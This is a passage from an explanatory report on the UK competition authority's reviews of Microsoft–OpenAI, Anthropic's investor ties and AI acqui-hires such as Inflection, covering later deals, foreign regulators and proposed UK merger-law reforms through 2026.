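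The published examples conflict on how independent OpenAI was from Microsoft. In the first half of 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a developer of software that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. As evidence of OpenAI's independence, Microsoft cited the launch of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers, and the addition of ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive.

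#### OpenAI changes its account

OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. It stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial work. In September 2024 it gave a different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, all of which the CMA redacted, and giving examples of how Microsoft had used what the CMA called "potential levers".

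By then OpenAI was planning to restructure its business, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to describe Microsoft as powerful, just as both companies had a reason to describe OpenAI as independent when the inquiry began. The CMA could compare these accounts with documents the companies had written before the inquiry, but readers cannot, because the published version omits most of what those documents said.

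The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. It cited the fact that OpenAI had found other investors, compute suppliers and commercial partners, even though this was against Microsoft's interests.

### Judging a deal that kept changing

Two of those three signs of independence, the new investors and the new suppliers, appeared after the inquiry began. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and said it reached its answer "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. It did not say what it would have found in the spring of 2024, when Microsoft still had its observer on the board and its exclusive rights over compute, and OpenAI had not yet raised its October funding.

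The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not currently have de facto control and that there had "therefore" been no change of control. This does not follow, because Microsoft could have gained control in 2023 and lost it by 2025. The findings about Altman's return are evidence against that possibility, since they concern November 2023. On compute, though, the CMA relied partly on terms agreed only six weeks earlier, and at phase 1 it only had to believe that there *might* have been a change of control.

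In the CMA's defence, an in-depth inquiry in 2025 into control that Microsoft no longer had would have found little to put right. Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed their partnership in response to the inquiry, which would have given the CMA some of the benefit of a remedy without having to prove its case. However, a formal remedy would have bound the companies, and these changes did not stop them from agreeing tighter terms later. The CMA protected itself to some extent by ruling only on the partnership "in its current form", so a later increase in control could still be a new merger.

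Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, said the inquiry had taken so long because Microsoft and OpenAI's relationship kept changing, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. That is a fair explanation of the later months, but the long inquiry also gave the companies time to change the facts on which the CMA would judge them.

### Did politics shape the outcome?

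The government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025 because it was unhappy with his response to its request to regulators for ways to stimulate growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had once run Amazon's UK business. In February the government instructed the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". The CMA issued its OpenAI decision in March.

The campaign group Foxglove, which had joined Article 19 and others in asking the CMA to examine the partnership, thought the timing was no coincidence. Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the decision for over a year, then found everything fine within weeks of a former Amazon boss becoming chair. She said large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

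When the BBC asked for a response, the CMA referred it to a LinkedIn article by Bamford. He wrote that the change of control the CMA was looking for had not happened, and that the finding was not "a clean bill of health" on competition. The CMA had to work within the limits set by Parliament.

The evidence for Foxglove's charge is mostly the timing, which also fits the CMA's explanation, because Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI's compute in the same month that Bokkerink left. The OpenAI decision was also consistent with the CMA's earlier ones. The CMA had found that the Mistral, Amazon and Google partnerships did not qualify while Bokkerink was still chair, and Bamford signed the Amazon and Google decisions as well as the OpenAI one.

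Political pressure might still have affected the outcome if the case was close. The line between a high degree of material influence and de facto control is a matter of judgement, and the CMA could have sent a doubtful case to phase 2. Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the decision, but that the CMA might also be relieved not to spend "political capital" on a contentious review. Weil saw the fifteen-month inquiry as an example of the overreach that the government was trying to curb. Nothing in the published decision shows that the CMA changed its view for political reasons, but so much of the evidence is redacted that outsiders cannot tell how close the case was.

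### The partnerships in late 2026

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft received 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with AWS, backed by Amazon. Windows Central put Amazon's deal at $50 billion and mentioned reports that Microsoft had considered legal action over it.

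Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated again in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud, though they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The companies are still closely tied, with OpenAI bringing Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). But Microsoft has given up the exclusive rights that most concerned the CMA, so de facto control looks less likely than it did in March 2025.

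Anthropic's ties to its investors have since grown. Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, and Google committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026, $30 billion of which depended on milestones (Nolan, 2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of those shares carries a vote. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%.

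Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has also come to rely more on the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these companies were its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest were hard to predict or mitigate.

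With commitments on this scale, Anthropic almost certainly passes the UK turnover test, one of the two tests that the Amazon investment failed. The CMA would still have to show material influence, and much of its reasoning about Google still applies, since Anthropic has several suppliers and its investors have no votes. But the CMA would have to reassess Anthropic's reliance on the three clouds for sales, which has grown. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, a question the CMA left open, Amazon could argue, as Microsoft did, that the time to challenge it has passed.

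There is no public sign that the CMA has reopened any of the three cases. When last checked in June 2026, its page on the OpenAI inquiry listed nothing after the full decision, which was published in April 2025. Authorities elsewhere have also looked at these partnerships. Germany's concluded in September 2023 that Microsoft had not broken German merger rules, according to Article 19. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic created "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

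The CMA has meanwhile turned to a power that does not require a merger. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then regulate the company's conduct there. In October 2026 it consulted on a proposed decision to designate Microsoft in business software, one of the markets where it had feared Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models. The CMA would not need to show that Microsoft controls OpenAI to use this power.

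## Acqui-hires after the Inflection ruling: commentary, later deals and changes in the law, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers call a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection an acqui-hire. The buyer recruits most of a company's staff, often takes a licence to its technology, and leaves the company with its owners. Under the CMA's guidance, a team could already count as an enterprise, but Weil noted that the CMA had never considered an acqui-hire of this kind. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have all made similar deals since Microsoft's, so it matters how far the CMA's reasoning extends.

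### How far the ruling reaches

People who see acqui-hires as a way around merger control see the ruling as closing a gap. Thurrott's *UK CMA OKs Microsoft's Hiring of Inflection Team* argued that Microsoft had "effectively acquired Inflection without literally doing so" and had bypassed regulators. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, made the economic case in its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), saying that acqui-hires were ultimately about moving a company's competitive potential to the buyer by hiring its skilled employees.

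The CMA agreed that the form of the deal did not matter, but its ruling only partly closes the gap. Companies still do not have to tell the CMA about most deals in advance, and Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft before the formal review began. In its published decision, the CMA made no finding that Microsoft chose the structure to avoid review.

Weil called the decision a "significant expansion" in how the CMA applies its powers, though it added that not every transfer of employees would count. That fairly describes the CMA's practice, but the rule the CMA relied on was older. Nobody has tested the CMA's view in court, and Microsoft had little reason to challenge a decision that let it keep the team. Linklaters pointed out that, unless a company challenges them, such decisions show only how the CMA understands its own powers.

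A much smaller team than Inflection's could also qualify as an enterprise, because the CMA said that the Act sets no minimum scale for one and requires no particular combination of assets. The ruling could be read more narrowly, since the CMA also said that its assessment depended on the facts of each case, and Inflection's facts were unusually strong. Almost everyone moved, Microsoft took a licence to the technology, and Inflection's shareholders accepted money to waive their claims.

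Microsoft objected that the ruling would catch ordinary recruitment. Most recruitment is safe, because an employer that hires a few engineers from a rival rarely gets a working team with its own projects, let alone a licence to what the team built. The position is less certain for larger groups, because the CMA did not say how much of a team has to move and redacted the number of Inflection employees who did.

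The ruling could also affect start-ups that cannot keep up with their competitors. Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to the US National Association of Attorneys General. Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million, about half the amount Inflection had raised. A deal like this can recover some of the investors' money, but a buyer that expects a long review may offer less or walk away. The CMA, however, cleared this deal less than six months after it was announced.

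Because the CMA cleared the deal, critics could make the opposite complaint, that the ruling changes little in practice. Weil thought the CMA had probably cleared it because it found that Inflection had no strong innovation capabilities compared with its competitors. Weil contrasted this with the CMA's more cautious approach to Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. The CMA might therefore decide differently if the team came from a stronger start-up.

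The CMA would then need a remedy, which Linklaters expected to be particularly complex because the CMA has limited power to make people change employers, although in the Giphy case it had found ways to give staff an incentive to move. Cancelling the licence would achieve less, since the CMA itself had reasoned that Inflection's technology would soon lose its value without people to develop it. The CMA's power over acqui-hires is therefore most effective before the staff move, but that is also when the CMA is least likely to know about the deal.

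### Why Brussels and Bonn did not review the deal

The European Commission also decided that Microsoft's deal was a merger, or "concentration" in EU law. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced its statement of 18 September 2024, issued two weeks after the CMA's decision. The Commission considered that Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's position in both foundation models and chatbots. It treated the AI studio as a different activity that the "new Inflection" was turning to. Microsoft had told the CMA almost the opposite, that the studio was Inflection's business and that Inflection had kept it.

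The Commission could not review the deal on its own initiative because the companies did not meet the EU's notification thresholds. Seven member states had asked it to take the case. But earlier that month, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that the Commission could not accept such requests from states with no power to review the deal themselves. All seven withdrew their requests, as The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reported. The Dutch authority, ACM, which had made one of the requests, argued for a new power to call in deals below its own thresholds.

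The Bundeskartellamt then examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders to decide whether German law covered the deal. On 29 November 2024 it concluded that hiring the workforce and licensing the key technology amounted to a de facto takeover. Inflection's German turnover was too low for a review, but German law has an alternative test for deals worth more than €400 million, and this deal exceeded that value. The €400 million threshold is therefore an official lower limit for the price that the CMA redacted, and it is consistent with the press figure of $650 million.

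The alternative test also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and the Bundeskartellamt decided that Pi had too few German users. Pi's UK audience was also small, but the British test combined it with the much larger audience of Microsoft and OpenAI. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) inferred that the Bundeskartellamt had attributed all of Inflection's turnover to the deal, because it thought the employees and agreements accounted for all of the company's competitive potential.

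According to Noerr's *Aqui-hire*, Mundt proposed extending the German test by lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential future business in Germany. The second change might have covered the Inflection deal, but Noerr feared that it would make the test less predictable. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025) suggested using the EU's ban on abuse of dominance where merger thresholds are not met. That would help only if the buyer was already dominant.

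### The United States and the question of avoidance

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not appear to have published any decision on Microsoft and Inflection. US law requires companies to notify mergers above a size threshold, which was $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The Inflection deal was large enough if the press figure is right, but it is unclear whether recruiting staff and buying a licence counts as a notifiable transaction. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) concluded that this depends on the facts of each deal, and that the FTC can investigate a deal whether or not it is notifiable.

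Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review. US rules forbid companies to structure a deal to avoid notification, so the companies' purpose matters more there than in Britain, where the CMA could find a merger without deciding why Microsoft had avoided a takeover. Ferguson ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but was considering further guidance, according to a WilmerHale article republished on Mondaq.

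### The UK thresholds since January 2025

The CMA reviewed the Inflection deal under size tests that Parliament has since changed. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the turnover threshold for the target from £70 million to £100 million, as Bird & Bird's *UK competition law powers* (2023) explained when the law was still a bill. The share of supply test remains at 25%, but now applies only if at least one side has more than £10 million of UK turnover.

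The Act also added a third way for a deal to qualify for CMA review, which lawyers call the hybrid test. One party, normally the buyer, must have at least 33% of the UK supply of some type of goods or services and more than £350 million of UK turnover. The other needs only a link to the UK, such as customers there. The two need not supply the same thing, and the deal need not increase anyone's share. CMS's *Competition reform and the UK's answer to Big Tech* said the CMA had "stretched" the share of supply test to reach mergers between companies that did not compete directly, and would no longer have to.

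The table applies the current tests to two of the 2024 cases, using the facts as they stood then.

| Test | Microsoft–Inflection | Amazon–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover: target above £100 million | Not met: Inflection was below £70 million | Not met: Anthropic had no more than £70 million |
| Share of supply: 25%, with an increase | Met, if ChatGPT counts as Microsoft's | Not met on any basis the CMA found |
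| Hybrid: 33% and £350 million on one side, a UK link on the other | Almost certainly met | Probably met |

The CMA redacted Microsoft's UK turnover, but put its worldwide turnover for 2023 at about $212 billion. Microsoft's UK turnover would exceed £350 million if it were just over 0.2% of that. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60–70% of UK chatbot visits, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. Microsoft would therefore have the necessary share if the CMA again counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. The CMA could instead leave OpenAI out and use another Microsoft product, such as business software, although the decision gives no share for that. Pi's UK users would provide the necessary link to the UK. Microsoft's argument that the engineers brought no market share would no longer matter.

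The change could have made more difference to Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which failed both of the old tests. Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million, and Anthropic had UK customers. Amazon's share of a suitable UK market is not known from the inquiry, because the CMA did not publish the shares it calculated. If Amazon had a third of cloud services or online retail, which are obvious candidates, the deal would have been large enough, and the CMA would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, a question it left open in 2024.

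The CMA cannot review a deal it does not know about, however large. The 2024 Act requires companies with strategic market status to report some acquisitions worth at least £25 million before completing them. The duty applies only when the company's shares or votes in the target reach 15%, 25% or 50%, so it would not have covered the Inflection deal even if Microsoft had held that status.

### Applying the ruling to later deals

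Amazon's deal with Adept, another AI start-up, came three months after Microsoft's with Inflection. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, published by the American Action Forum, a US think tank, reported that the founders and about 66% of the employees left for Amazon. Amazon also licensed Adept's technology. About a third of the staff stayed, a much larger group than at Inflection, but those who left could still count as an enterprise, because an enterprise can be part of a business. The CMA's reasoning would probably cover them if they included the core developers and continued Adept's work at Amazon. The case would be weaker if Amazon had spread them among unrelated projects, because the benefit of hiring them together would soon disappear.

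In 2025 Google licensed technology from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its employees. Google took no stake, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC to reportedly closely review big tech talent deals from startups*. This deal looks less like the Inflection one. A chief executive and some employees might still be the core of a small company, but the CMA would have to show that they were a working team and that a recognisable part of Windsurf's activity had gone with them. The licence would help the CMA's case but would not be enough on its own.

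Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 was closer to Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. Forbes called the deal "a merger without the paperwork", as the National Association of Attorneys General noted. Groq could go on using its own designs, but Inflection could also keep using its technology, and the CMA still rejected Microsoft's argument. Any CMA decision would depend on how many of Groq's engineers followed Ross and whether they carried on developing the same chips. Without the original team, chip designs may also keep their value for longer than chatbots do, in which case the CMA would have to give the licence more weight than it did with Inflection.

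In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A voting stake of that size would ordinarily give Meta at least material influence over Scale AI, so the CMA would not need to treat the people Meta hired as an enterprise. If the shares carried no votes, the CMA would have to look at the rest of the relationship, as it did with Google and Anthropic.

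No competition authority appears to have published a decision on any of these four deals. The CMA's usual four-month period expired long ago, unless material facts remained secret. In the United States, three Democratic senators asked the FTC and the Department of Justice to scrutinise such deals and "block or reverse them" if they broke the law (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, in *Letter to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission*). Reversing one would raise the problem Linklaters saw in Britain, that the employees may not want to go back. WilmerHale reported that the European Commission's outgoing antitrust chief said in August 2025 that the Commission was encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires below the EU thresholds. Since the Illumina ruling, states can refer only those deals that they have the power to review themselves.

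### Plans to narrow the CMA's reach

While regulators elsewhere looked for ways to cover more of these deals, the UK government wanted to make the CMA's jurisdiction more predictable. In March 2025 it announced that it would consult on changing the law. The CMA proposed clearer guidance on material influence and share of supply, and issued a revised version in October 2025. According to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, this added some clarity, but lawyers still widely expected legislation.

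In January 2026, the government proposed replacing the CMA's open-ended discretion with closed lists. The CMA can currently use any criterion "of whatever nature" to assess share of supply. According to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026), the government would limit it to criteria based on value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. Web visits, which the CMA used in the Inflection case, are not on the list. Under the proposed rules, the CMA could have called them a measure of quantity, but Microsoft would have had another ground for objection.

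The government proposed a list of five factors for material influence, according to Willkie. Macfarlanes pointed out in Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime* that one of them, "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", is broad enough to include the cloud contracts and loans in the AI cases. It concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI inquiries. As Weil had predicted in 2025, the lists would also not affect the acqui-hire ruling, because they do not change the meaning of an enterprise.

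UK Private Capital, the investors' trade body, welcomed the lists but asked the government to go further and consider replacing material influence with "decisive influence", the higher standard that many other countries use. That would probably have ruled out inquiries into Mistral and Anthropic, where even material influence was in doubt. It would have made no difference in the case of Inflection's team, because Microsoft controlled the team completely once it had hired them. In its response to the consultation, the CMA said that more sweeping changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty.

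The government confirmed on 13 May 2026 that it planned a Competition Reform Bill. In *Pushing ahead*, Norton Rose Fulbright expected the new jurisdiction tests to make little practical difference. The firm was more concerned about a plan to replace the independent panels that decide phase 2 cases with committees of the CMA's board, joined by outside experts. Critics feared that this would increase the risk, or at least the appearance, of political influence, which Foxglove had already alleged in the OpenAI case. None of the AI cases reached phase 2, so the change would not have affected who decided them.

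The bill has not become law, and there is no public sign that ministers have introduced it in Parliament. On 30 October 2026 the consultation page for the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* still said that officials were analysing the responses. A notice on the page said the proposals dated from the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", which has since left office. Until Parliament changes the law, the CMA can still choose its own criteria for share of supply and weigh any factor it thinks relevant to material influence.
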